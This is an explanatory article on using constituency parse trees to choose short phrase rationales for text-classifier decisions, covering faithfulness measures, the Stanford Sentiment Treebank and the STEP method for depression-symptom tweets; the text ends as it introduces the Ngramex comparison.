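# Using Constituency Parse Trees to Choose Short Phrases That Explain a Text Classifier's Decisions

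## Text classifiers, rationales and constituency trees

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, called labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. Accurate classifiers are mostly neural networks, and people can learn very little from the numbers inside a network about why a particular review was labelled negative. A common remedy is to present some of the words in the text as the reason. Even a short sentence offers a great many possible selections of words. A constituency parse tree, the diagram linguists use to split a sentence into nested phrases, narrows the choice to a few dozen grammatical units for a sentence of ordinary length, and several explanation methods start from it.

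### What goes in and what comes out

*From outputs to insights*, a survey by Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), describes text classification as assigning one of a fixed number of labels to a sequence of words. A neural classifier typically turns the text into a vector, computes a score for each label, and applies the softmax function to convert the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the decision. Given "The film is not very interesting", a two-label sentiment classifier might assign a probability of 0.94 to negative and 0.06 to positive. Many explanation methods change the text and measure how much the 0.94 changes.

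The simplest sort of explanation gives each word its own score and displays the scores as a heat-map. This runs into trouble with something as ordinary as "not good". On its own "good" is positive, and "not" is hardly anything. The negative meaning comes from putting them together, and there's no natural way to divide it between them. A heat-map can put all the weight on "not", or color both words negative, but either way the reader can't tell whether the two words acted jointly or each pulled in the same direction separately. Highlighting "not good" as a unit at least identifies the combination. (It has its own blind spot, since it doesn't show how much each word inside the phrase matters.)

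In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the problem to an assumption behind heat-maps, that different parts of the input contribute independently. They say the field relies on this assumption, but they do not endorse it.

### Explaining from outside, or building the explanation in

The highlighted text is a *rationale*, a part of the input offered as the reason for the label. Mendez Guzman and colleagues trace the practice to 2007, when Zaidan and colleagues had a person mark the telling passages in movie reviews to train better classifiers. Some researchers also use the word for explanations written in new sentences, but here it always means a piece of the original text.

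*Post-hoc* explanation gets a rationale by probing the classifier after training, without changing it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes LIME, a 2016 method that makes many altered copies of the text, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple model to the results. Gradient methods, which compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, need access to the classifier's internals, but LIME does not. Most tree-based methods don't need that access either. One of them, STEP, looks for phrases that receive the same label as the whole tweet (Farruque, Goebel and colleagues, 2021, *STEP-EZ*).

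The alternative is to train a system that can only classify by way of a rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the work between two networks. A generator reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and an encoder makes the prediction from the selected words only. The two networks train together, and nobody tells the generator which words are right. What guides it is a cost with three parts:

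```
cost = prediction error
     + λ1 × (number of words selected)
     + λ2 × (number of switches between selected and unselected)
```

The second term keeps rationales short. The third favors consecutive words, since three adjacent words in the middle of a review add two switches to the penalty, while three scattered words add six. On beer reviews with star ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell, a good rationale for a five-star appearance would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". With a recurrent network of the time, 96% of the words selected for appearance fell in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that picked words by attention weight (the weight a network gives each word when combining them). The method uses no grammar, and its preference for phrases comes only from the switching penalty.

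This design guarantees that a word left out of the selection cannot contribute to the prediction, which is more than any post-hoc method offers. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which still builds on the 2016 framework, calls this "certification of exclusion". But the generator has read the entire text, and the guarantee doesn't cover why it selected what it did. Mendez Guzman and colleagues note that joint training can also degenerate, with one network overfitting to noise from the other until the rationales are nonsense. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Training a new classifier this way also doesn't explain one that is already in use. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the framework explains the connection between texts and labels, rather than the output of a specific model.

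### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of a good rationale that a lot of earlier work had conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge believes a false account of how the model made the prediction, which is arguably worse than having no account.

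They therefore argue that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking whether a rationale was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the rationale. Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system, even though none of its highlights would be faithful.

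*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives some evidence that the two properties do not always occur together. It applied automatic tests of faithfulness to human-marked rationales from six datasets. On five of the six, the rationales were less adequate substitutes for the full text with RoBERTa, then a strong neural model, than with logistic regression or a random forest. So the more accurate model usually needed more than the words people had marked.

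### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual tests come from DeYoung and colleagues, whose benchmark ERASER collected seven datasets with human rationales. Write *x* for the full text, *r* for the rationale, *x \ r* for the text with the rationale removed, and *m(·)ⱼ* for the probability that the model gives to label *j*, the one it predicted for the full text. Then:

```
sufficiency       =  m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ
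comprehensiveness =  m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ
```

Sufficiency measures how much the prediction weakens when the classifier is given only the rationale, so a small value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it weakens when the rationale is removed from the text, so a large value is good.

In the film sentence, with invented numbers, the full text gets 0.94 for negative. The phrase "is not very interesting" alone gets 0.92, and the remaining text, "The film", gets 0.50. Sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44, which are both good. The phrase "very interesting" alone might get only 0.04 for negative, because without the "not" it is praise. Its sufficiency would then be 0.94 − 0.04 = 0.90, which is very poor.

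Sufficiency can also be negative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a positive movie review with the rationale "the greatest family-oriented". The rationale alone gets a higher positive probability than the full sentence, because the rest of the sentence lowers it.

Papers differ on whether high or low sufficiency is better. Carton and colleagues report one minus the drop (counting a negative drop as zero), so higher is better, and *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) follows them. On their scale, "is not very interesting" would score 0.98. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) also calls a rationale faithful when its sufficiency is high. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) and *Disagreeing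 Rationales* (2026) keep the original direction. Sufficiency below always means the ERASER difference, where lower is better.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words by importance, using movie reviews and a 2019 classifier built on the language model BERT. They averaged the scores over rationales made of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. "Agreement" measures how well the ranking matched the words that people had marked, and higher is better.

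| Ranking of words | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's rationales matched human ones barely better than chance, but LIME led on comprehensiveness and tied with attention on sufficiency. The best method for plausibility was therefore different from the best method for measured faithfulness.

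The two faithfulness measures can also disagree with each other, and one reason is redundancy. Carton and colleagues show a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, of which the annotator marked one. That one was enough for the model to call the comment an attack, so sufficiency was perfect. But removing it changed almost nothing, because the other attack was still there, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank rationales in opposite orders. They construct a model with four input features and two rationales of two features each. Rescaled to probabilities, one rationale has sufficiency 0.65 and comprehensiveness 0.75, and the other has 0.70 and 0.95. The first is therefore better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second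 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure is a substantive decision that has to be justified by the intended use of the explanation.

Even an empty rationale can have low sufficiency. One of Carton and colleagues' classifiers answered "no attack" for an empty input, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment had a near-perfect sufficiency of 0.029. They recommend measuring against that empty-input baseline. Kamp and colleagues add that scores also depend on the model. Averaged over each dataset, human rationales mostly left BERT less confident than the full text did, and mostly left the newer ModernBERT more confident. In their view, sufficiency gives only relative information. It can be used to compare phrases for a given classifier and text, which is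 most of what choosing among phrases requires.

Kamp and colleagues also point out that deleting words often leaves an ungrammatical string, and classifiers can behave irregularly on those. This is one practical argument for drawing rationales from a parse tree, because the rationale is then an ordinary English phrase, even if the text left after removing it may not be grammatical.

### Constituency trees

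A constituency tree starts from the observation that words group into units, and those units into larger ones. A sentence typically consists of a noun phrase (the subject) and a verb phrase (the predicate), and each of these has pieces of its own, as Shi (2026), in *Lecture 7*, lays out for students. For the film sentence:

```
(S (NP The film)
   (VP is not
       (ADJP very interesting)))
```

S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and ADJP an adjective phrase. Each pair of brackets is a node of the tree, and so is each word at the bottom. The words under any one node form a *constituent*. This tree has ten constituents: the whole sentence, "The film", "is not very interesting", "very interesting", and the six words. "Not very interesting" is missing, though many people would choose it. Its absence depends partly on convention. If every phrase had to split into exactly two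 parts, the verb phrase would need one more node, covering either "is not" or "not very interesting".

A dependency tree instead links each word to the word it depends on ("very" to "interesting") and has no separate nodes for phrases.

Constituents tend to feel like natural units. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* with six titles that are not constituents, including *Love Actually*. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had listed them to point out that such titles are extremely rare. Jurafsky and Martin then quote Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", which has two possible trees, depending on who was wearing the pajamas. A *parser*, a program that builds trees, has to pick one of them.

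### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Much of the research on phrases and sentiment relies on one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They ran 11,855 sentences from movie reviews through the Stanford parser and collected all 215,154 phrases in the resulting trees. Three people rated each phrase on a 25-point slider from very negative to very positive. The ratings mostly fell into five classes, which became the standard labels, though many later experiments use only positive and negative.

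The raters saw the phrases in random order, so that the surrounding text would not sway them. Somebody rating "very interesting" would not have known that "not" came before it in the review, much like a classifier when an explanation method gives it a phrase without its context. Rating each phrase separately also shows how sentiment changes as phrases combine into larger ones higher in the tree. In Socher and colleagues' example, "not" and "very" are neutral, "good" is positive, "very good" is very positive, and "not very good" is negative. Most of the short phrases in SST were neutral, and strong sentiment tended to appear in longer ones, an early sign that a rationale can be too short to convey its label.

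SST did not come with rationales, so Carton and colleagues made some by flattening the phrase ratings into one set of highlighted words per sentence. On average, 6.5 of a sentence's 19.3 words were highlighted. Kamp and colleagues reused the approach in 2025. These rationales are based on people's ratings of phrases that a parser had extracted. An explanation's agreement with them is evidence that it is plausible, but a classifier trained on the same sentences may have reached its labels some other way.

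## Which phrases a parse tree puts forward

An explanation method that uses a parse tree first lists the phrases it can choose from. At each node, it records the words underneath, in order, as a *candidate phrase*, a constituent that might be the rationale. The classifier isn't used in this step. A phrase that isn't on the list can't appear in the explanation, even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

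### Turning nodes into phrases

Parsers usually print more nodes than there are distinct phrases. Here is the film sentence again, now with the part-of-speech tag that a parser puts on each word (DT for a determiner, NN for a noun, VBZ for a verb, RB for an adverb, JJ for an adjective):

```
(S (NP (DT The) (NN film))
   (VP (VBZ is) (RB not)
       (ADJP (RB very) (JJ interesting))))
```

Counting phrases, tags and words, the tree has sixteen nodes. But a node with only one child covers exactly the same words as the child, so every tag duplicates the word below it. That leaves ten different candidates:

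| Candidate phrase | Nodes that cover exactly these words | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| The film is not very interesting | S | 6 |
| is not very interesting | VP | 4 |
| The film | NP | 2 |
| very interesting | ADJP | 2 |
| The | DT, word | 1 |
| film | NN, word | 1 |
| is | VBZ, word | 1 |
| not | RB, word | 1 |
| very | RB, word | 1 |
| interesting | JJ, word | 1 |

Longer chains are common. In "It bored me", the word "It" appears three times, as a noun phrase, a pronoun tag and a word.

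In STEP, Farruque and colleagues store each result under the words of the phrase, so duplicate phrases share one entry. In *LS-Tree*, Chen and Jordan (2019) identify each node by the positions of its words. The difference matters when a word occurs twice, as in "a good cast in a film that is not good". If the classifier is given either "good" alone, the input is the same, so one entry is enough. But removing the first "good" leaves a different text from removing the second, so a method that measures comprehensiveness needs a separate entry for each.

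Removing duplicates across a whole dataset also reduces the number of phrases to rate. Socher and colleagues used binary trees, in which every branching node has exactly two children, for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With sentences averaging about 19 words, their trees must have around 440,000 nodes in total, roughly twice the number of distinct phrases that needed a rating.

### Counting the candidates

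Joining *n* words into a sentence, two pieces at a time, takes *n* − 1 joins, and each join makes one larger phrase. A binary tree therefore has *n* words plus *n* − 1 larger phrases, or 2*n* − 1 candidates. A node with three or more children replaces several joins and lowers the count, which is why the film sentence has ten candidates rather than eleven.

Without a tree, the obvious alternative is to try every unbroken run of words. A sentence of *n* words has *n* runs of one word, *n* − 1 of two words, and so on down to one run of all *n* words, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If the words don't have to be next to each other, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible selections, because each word can be in or out and the empty selection is discarded.

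| Candidates | Formula | 6 words | 20 words | 326 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes of a binary tree (the maximum) | 2*n* − 1 | 11 | 39 | 651 |
| Contiguous spans | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 21 | 210 | 53,301 |
| Word subsets | 2ⁿ − 1 | 63 | 1,048,575 | about 10⁹⁸ |

The last column is the average length of the IMDB movie reviews that Chen and Jordan used. They parse each sentence of a review separately and join the trees under one extra node.

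Testing whether a phrase is sufficient takes one call to the classifier. If a call takes a hundredth of a second, the 20-word sentence needs 0.4 seconds for the tree, about two seconds for all spans, and almost three hours for all subsets. (Measuring comprehensiveness as well doubles the first two figures. It doesn't double the third, because whatever is left after removing a subset is another subset.)

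The tree greatly reduces the number of calls compared with subsets, but only by a factor of five compared with spans, and two seconds is a short wait. The number of calls is therefore a weak reason to prefer constituents over spans for a single sentence. It is a better reason for the long review, where the factor is about 80.

Another reason to score fewer phrases is to make the explanation easier to read. In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) chose not to score every span, even though their method could score extra phrases with almost no added computation. They argue that most spans overlap trivially with others and that the redundant scores could overwhelm users.

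Their method, REAT, explains recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a vector called the hidden state. At each step *t* the network keeps a fraction α of the old state and adds something new. The score of a phrase running from word *q* to word *r*, for a label *c*, is whatever the phrase added to the state, reduced by whatever the network forgot before the end of the text at word *T*:

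```
score = W_c · [ (h_r − α_q···α_r · h_(q−1)) · α_(r+1)···α_T ]
```

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W_c* holds the output weights for the label, and the products inside the brackets are element-wise. One pass through the text produces all the values the formula needs for any phrase. Transformers such as BERT don't update a state this way, so the shortcut doesn't work for them.

### Every node, phrases only, or a few levels

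STEP and LS-Tree both keep every node. This gives a continuous path from the sentence down to each word, but many of the candidates are of little use. In a binary tree over 20 words, 20 of the 39 candidates are single words, and some of them will be words like "the" and "of". Keeping only phrases of two or more words leaves 19, but then a review whose only damning word is "boring" can't have that word as its explanation.

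The node labels allow other choices of phrases. *From Text to Graph* (2025), which describes an explanation method based on graph neural networks, has separate node types for noun, verb, prepositional and adjective phrases, among others. It treats an embedded clause with its own subject and predicate as a sentence. One could also keep only noun phrases.

Du and colleagues prefer to divide the sentence at a few levels: words, phrases and clauses. The pieces at each level don't overlap, so the reader sees two or three versions of the sentence, each divided more coarsely than the last. They present this as a use of the parse tree, but they actually split the text with two regular expressions over part-of-speech tags, one for noun chunks and one for verb chunks. "The movie doesn't serve up lots of laughs" becomes "The movie", "doesn't serve up" and "lots of laughs". A full parse would put the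 last two chunks together in one verb phrase. Neither pattern includes adjectives, so "very interesting" in the film sentence would belong to no chunk, which is an awkward gap when the task is sentiment classification.

They illustrate the levels with the sentence "The story may be new, but the movie doesn't serve up lots of laughs", which an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) classified as negative with 99.46% confidence. The word "does" counted against the negative label, while the chunk "doesn't serve up" counted strongly for it. At the clause level, the second half strongly supported the negative label, while the first half counted slightly against it. A phrase's REAT score is exactly the sum of its words' scores, because the intermediate states cancel, so these differences aren't evidence that the phrase has an effect its words lack. Choosing a larger unit changes what the reader sees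 but not the underlying scores.

Their faithfulness test doesn't show which unit to choose either. They took 142 review sentences joined by "but", deleted the half with the higher score, and measured how far the probability fell. With the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318, against 0.253 for the best older method; with a GRU, another recurrent network, it was 0.311 against 0.301. They tested only clauses, not noun and verb chunks, because deleting smaller pieces can cause a large drop merely by breaking the grammar.

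Non-overlapping units also leave fewer cases to check for methods that test combinations. Grouping twenty words into six phrases reduces the number of combinations from about a million to 64. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in training language models, to work out which parts of a generated text contributed to its score from a reward model, which for movie reviews is a sentiment classifier. Its units are single tokens (roughly words) for very short outputs, constituents for medium ones and sentences for long ones. It also restricts the combinations by using nested groups, varying the units inside one group while treating every other group as a block. The number of calls to the reward model then grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially. On a summarization task, training with constituents gained more reward per hour of computing than training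 with tokens, though the comparison shows a single run of each.

Using larger units doesn't by itself make it possible to test every combination. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as units, but its prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences still have between 32,768 and 16.8 million combinations, and the method samples at most 1,000 of them.

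For long texts, it may make more sense to score the sentences first and then split only the important ones into phrases. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this, splitting at most three sentences in its summarization experiments. For a review with 20 sentences of 20 words each, scoring every node of every binary tree means scoring 780 candidates. Scoring the 20 sentences and then the smaller nodes inside three of them reduces this to 134. The risk is that a sentence whose phrases cancel out gets a low score and is never split.

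Their phrases come from a dependency parse rather than a constituency tree. Starting at the root word, the algorithm turns each branch of up to ten tokens into a phrase, splits longer branches the same way, and then merges some fragments. For the film sentence, assuming a parse with "is" at the root, the first pass gives "The film", "is", "not" and "very interesting". These are nearly the same pieces as in the constituency tree, but without the larger phrases that contain them.

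*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) points out that removing individual words produces text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Going from coarse to fine doesn't solve this problem, which remains even when the words come from a sentence already known to be important. The paper favors whole sentences for many purposes but allows that words may suit tweets better. It also mentions using parts of sentences, but leaves open how to divide the sentences. A constituency tree provides one way to do this.

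### Choosing spans without syntax

There are also ways to keep the list manageable without a parser. The simplest is to cut the text into pieces of fixed length, which Farruque and colleagues compare with STEP. Other methods group words according to how the classifier behaves, or train a model to learn where an excerpt should start and stop.

*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) uses the last of these approaches. Its classifier selects excerpts of 3 to 10 consecutive words by choosing a start word and then an end word that depends on the start. It selects one excerpt for each of a fixed number of "concepts" learned in training, uses the excerpt to determine whether the concept is present, and predicts the label from these yes-or-no results. On news articles in four categories, it reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for a recurrent network that used the full text.

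The length limits alone remove almost half of the 210 spans in a 20-word sentence, leaving 116. They also remove "boring" and "very dull", which a parse tree would include as phrases. A tree would never include "made official what", one of the excerpts that Bouchacourt and Denoyer use to illustrate a politics concept, because it breaks off just as a new clause begins. The excerpt may work well enough as a sign that the article is about politics, but it's a strange reason to show someone.

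Swanson, Hsu and Suzgun (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Interpreting Stress in Natural Language*, look for several phrases at once. Their tree is a search tree, not a parse tree. Each node is a possible explanation, and the root is the full text of a Reddit post. Each step down the tree removes a word from either end of a phrase, or from the middle, which splits the phrase in two. An explanation may have at most three phrases of at least five tokens each and must cover between 20 and 50 percent of the post, limits they call arbitrary. Ignoring the coverage limit, a 100-token post still allows more than 580 million ways to choose three such phrases, so the program samples promising branches instead of trying everything.

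The search rewards phrases that a classifier labels as stressed. It can also favor phrases that reveal the topic of the post, such as relationships or money, or phrases that conceal it. With MentalRoBERTa, a language model for mental-health text, the average stress probability was 0.878 for the full posts, 0.830 for phrases that revealed the topic, and 0.430 for phrases that concealed it, so the classifier no longer labeled many of the concealing phrases as stressed. A parse tree doesn't itself favor phrases that reveal or conceal the topic, but a method could rank its constituents by the same reward.

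### Evidence that no single constituent covers

Whether "not very interesting" is a candidate depends on how the tree divides the verb phrase. Here is the flat version, with three children side by side, and the two binary ones:

```
flat:      (VP is not (ADJP very interesting))
binary 1:  (VP is (X not (ADJP very interesting)))
binary 2:  (VP (X is not) (ADJP very interesting))
```

Only the first binary version contains the phrase. Socher and colleagues draw "not very good" as a unit, joining "very good" first and then adding "not", but their example has no "is" before it. In one of Chen and Jordan's trees, "is", "not" and "heartwarming or entertaining" are three siblings, as in the flat version. Two methods that explain the same classifier on the same sentence can therefore start from different lists of phrases only because their trees divide verb phrases differently.

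This hardly matters in the film sentence, since "is not very interesting" adds only the harmless word "is". It matters more in "The film is not very interesting despite its fine cast and lovely photography", where the smallest constituent containing both "not" and "interesting" may be the entire eleven-word verb phrase, including the praise for the cast and photography. A simple fix is to accept runs of neighboring children as candidates too. For the original flat verb phrase, this adds "is not" and "not very interesting", making twelve candidates instead of ten.

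*Learning Syntax from Naturally-Occurring Bracketings* (2021) gives some indication of how often people pick out spans that don't fit a parse tree. It compares reference parses with two kinds of spans that people had marked for other reasons: answers to questions about who did what in a sentence, and link texts in Wikipedia. The parse conflicted with 11.8% of the answers and 5.3% of the link texts. If "conflict" has its usual meaning in parsing, that a span crosses the edge of a constituent, these figures understate how often spans don't fit, because "not very interesting" crosses no edge but is still missing from the tree. The spans also weren't rationales, so the rate for explanations could be quite different.

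Some evidence consists of words that are separated in the text. One of the phrases that Socher and colleagues showed to their raters was "I simply can't recommend it enough". "Can't recommend it" is a complaint on its own, but adding "enough" makes it praise. The two words that matter most, "can't" and "enough", are apart, but the tree can still offer a phrase that contains both. Dependency trees sometimes have branches with gaps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn each continuous stretch of such a branch into a separate phrase, which keeps the phrases readable but separates words that the parse had connected.

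The loss is greater when the evidence is in different branches. In "Nobody in the audience at the late showing laughed", the first and last words express the complaint, and the only constituent that contains both is the whole sentence. In "The trailer promised a comedy. I counted one joke.", the complaint depends on both sentences, and the only constituent that can contain both is the whole text, which is a constituent only if the method joins the two trees. Chen and Jordan join the trees but don't consider interactions between sentences in their experiments.

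A rationale can also be a set of constituents. "Nobody" and "laughed" are both in the tree, so the method can return the two together, and the same approach works for every example above. But each word is a constituent, so every selection of words is a set of constituents, and a method that permits any set has 1,048,575 possibilities to consider for 20 words. Limiting the sets to pairs reduces this number. The 39 nodes of a binary tree form 741 pairs, and at least 361 remain after discarding those in which one phrase contains the other. That is still more than the 210 contiguous spans, so searching pairs of constituents takes more computation than ignoring the tree and trying every span, although it can find split evidence that no span isolates.

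Judging phrases one at a time and then collecting the good ones takes much less computation. Swanson and colleagues score each phrase in a set separately and take the average, which would miss what "Nobody" and "laughed" mean together. Carton and colleagues also judged phrases individually when they made rationales for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Working down from the top of the tree, they kept a phrase if its sentiment was stronger, in either direction, than that of anything inside it. In the treebank's example, "very good" is very positive and "not very good" is only moderately negative, so applying their rule literally would drop the larger phrase and keep the smaller one. Unless some phrase higher up is stronger still, the rule would highlight "very good" even in a negative review.

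## Choosing the phrases that keep the label: the STEP algorithm

The simplest way to choose among the candidate phrases from a parse tree is to run the classifier on each one alone and see which label it assigns. A phrase that gets the same label as the full text is a *label-keeping phrase*. STEP, short for Syntax Tree-Guided Semantic Explanation, collects every label-keeping phrase in the tree and sorts them by score. Farruque and colleagues designed it in 2021 for a classifier that looks for symptoms of depression in tweets, where a clinician might want to know which words indicated which symptom.

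### Labeling tweets without training examples

DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, lists nine symptoms of major depression, including low mood, disturbed sleep and feelings of worthlessness. Very few tweets had labels for individual symptoms, so Farruque, Goebel and colleagues first had to make some. In *Explainable Zero-Shot Modelling of Clinical Depression Symptoms from Text*, the conference version of the study, they started from tweets that experts at the University of Montpellier had already sorted into depressive and non-depressive. They discussed the confusing ones with a clinician and then labeled the tweets by symptom. The same annotator labeled them twice, with a test-retest reliability of 0.85. The conference version has 255 labeled tweets and the preprint has 256.

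That is too few to train a neural network well, so they used *zero-shot* classification, which needs no labeled examples. The classifier compares the text with short descriptions of each label and assigns the label whose description is closest. For disturbed sleep, the descriptions included "Insomnia", "Hypersomnia" (sleeping too much) and "Reduced sleep". The descriptions came from DSM-5, a rating scale that clinicians fill in, and an existing lexicon of phrases that express depressive symptoms.

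They measured closeness in two ways. An *embedding* model turns the text and the description into vectors *u* and *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

```
cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

An *entailment* model instead takes the two together as input and estimates the probability that the description follows from the text. Either way, a tweet such as "It's 3 am, and I am still awake" should score higher with "Insomnia" than with "Loss of interest", which would give it the label disturbed sleep.

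Three of these classifiers matter for STEP. DSE averages word vectors trained on writing about depression. USE, the Universal Sentence Encoder of 2018, produces one vector for the whole text. BART is a language model trained on entailment. Farruque and colleagues tested them on three random splits of the data, each with 51 test tweets, and measured Micro-F1, which pools all the decisions about tweets and symptoms and penalizes both missed symptoms and false alarms. BART scored 0.5205, USE 0.5142 and DSE 0.4557. BERT, fine-tuned on the other 204 tweets, scored 0.3299, and assigning every symptom to every tweet scored 0.2323. The zero-shot classifiers were clearly the best available but still made many mistakes.

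Zero-shot classification has since improved. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 datasets of sentiment, topic, intent and emotion. Making entailment models larger no longer improves them much. A reranker, a model built to sort search results by relevance, scored highest, with a Macro-F1 (the average F1 over classes) of 0.72. Good embedding models scored slightly lower. STEP needs only a label and a score, so any of these could replace the 2021 models.

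Language models still have difficulty recognizing depression symptoms. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters the name and definition of a symptom and asked whether a sentence was evidence of it. Weighted F1, which gives common symptoms more weight, was between 0.227 and 0.296. Adding a written guideline for each symptom, which a larger model had derived from labeled examples, raised the best score to 0.389. These figures aren't comparable with the 2021 ones, because the researchers deliberately included test sentences that mention a symptom only as past or hypothetical. Cutting a text into phrases can lose this context. The phrase "cry every night", cut from "I used to cry every night", doesn't show that the crying has stopped.

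### STEP line by line

The algorithm is short:

```
tree   = parse(text)
target = label(text)
kept   = empty dictionary

for each node in tree, top level first, left to right:
    phrase = words under the node
    if label(phrase) is target:
        kept[phrase] = score(phrase, target)

return phrases in kept, highest score first
```

The first line of the algorithm calls a parser, and every later step depends on the tree it returns. Tweets are hard to parse. Farruque (2023) acknowledges this dependence in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Natural Language Modelling of Clinical Depression*, and adds that the analysis treats each tweet as a single sentence.

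The second line labels the whole text, using the description that matches it best. A tweet can express several symptoms, but STEP explains only the top one. To explain the others, a user could rerun it with each one as the target.

The loop goes through the tree *breadth-first*, visiting the whole sentence, then the phrases directly below it, then the phrases below those, down to the words. This order doesn't affect the result, except perhaps in breaking ties, because the last line sorts everything by score. It does matter that the loop never stops early, because STEP still checks the smaller phrases inside a phrase that loses the label. For example, a classifier might label "a wonderful cast in a dull film" positive, but STEP would still find the negative phrase "a dull film" inside it.

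The test in the loop is lenient because a phrase only has to get the same label as the full text, even if its score is much lower. With two labels, any probability above 0.5 for that label is enough. Finding the shortest phrase that is really adequate takes a stricter threshold.

The test is even more lenient with zero-shot symptom labels, because the classifier always picks the closest symptom, even for a word like "the". If such words were spread evenly over nine symptoms, about one in nine would match the tweet's label by chance. A tweet of 20 such words would then produce about two accidental one-word explanations.

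The score in the last two lines is the phrase's similarity to the description that best matched the whole tweet. A phrase can therefore keep the label because of one description but be scored against another. For example, the tweet "I lie awake all night and then sleep all day" might be closest to "Insomnia", while the phrase "sleep all day" is probably closer to "Hypersomnia". Both descriptions belong to disturbed sleep, so STEP keeps the phrase, but it will probably rank it low because it scores it against "Insomnia".

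The number of model runs also depends on the classifier. For a 20-word binary tree with 39 distinct phrases, an embedding model needs 39 runs, plus one for each description, whose embedding can be saved and reused. An entailment model has to read every phrase together with every description, so with ten descriptions it needs 390 runs.

Following Chomsky, Farruque notes that people understand a sentence by combining words at both a syntactic and a semantic level, and STEP uses a syntax tree to reflect this. That is a reason to expect explanations that are plausible to readers, but it has less to do with faithfulness, and nothing to do with it in the case of DSE. DSE averages word vectors without representing phrases or word order, so it would give "is not very interesting" exactly the same score as "interesting very not is".

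### STEP on the film sentence

This example uses a new set of invented probabilities for "The film is not very interesting". The classifier gives the whole sentence a 0.95 probability of being negative and "is not very interesting" 0.93. It gives "not" by itself 0.78 because the word appeared in many bad reviews in the training data. Every other node gets less than 0.5.

STEP visits the ten candidates in this order:

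1. the whole sentence (kept)
2. "The film", "is not very interesting" (the second is kept)
3. "The", "film", "is", "not", "very interesting" (only "not" is kept)
4. "very", "interesting" (neither is kept)

Sorted by score, the explanation is "The film is not very interesting", "is not very interesting" and "not".

The first of these always appears, because the root of the tree covers the whole text and so keeps its label. STEP therefore always returns the entire input as one of its explanations, and in the film sentence it ranks that explanation first. An obvious improvement is to leave out the root. An empty list would then mean that no smaller constituent keeps the label, which would suggest that the evidence is spread across the sentence.

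The second phrase is a good explanation, but the third is questionable. Although "not" matters in this sentence, STEP would return it for any negative review that contains the word, including one that says "not all bad", because it tests each phrase alone and so ignores what the phrase contributes to the text around it.

The list also doesn't show where the label changes. The classifier labels "very interesting" positive and the verb phrase around it negative, so the change must happen where "is" and "not" join the phrase. STEP computes both labels but discards the phrases that don't keep the label and flattens the rest into a ranked list. Farruque wanted the method to show how neighboring phrases contribute to the label. Printing the tree with a label on every node would do this better, with no extra calls to the classifier.

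### The rival method, ngramex

Farruque and colleagues tested whether the tree helps by comparing STEP with *Ngramex*, a method that doesn't use one. *Ngramex* cuts the text into pieces of a fixed number of words, three in the reported experiments. Like STEP, it then keeps the pieces with the same label as the text and sorts them by score.

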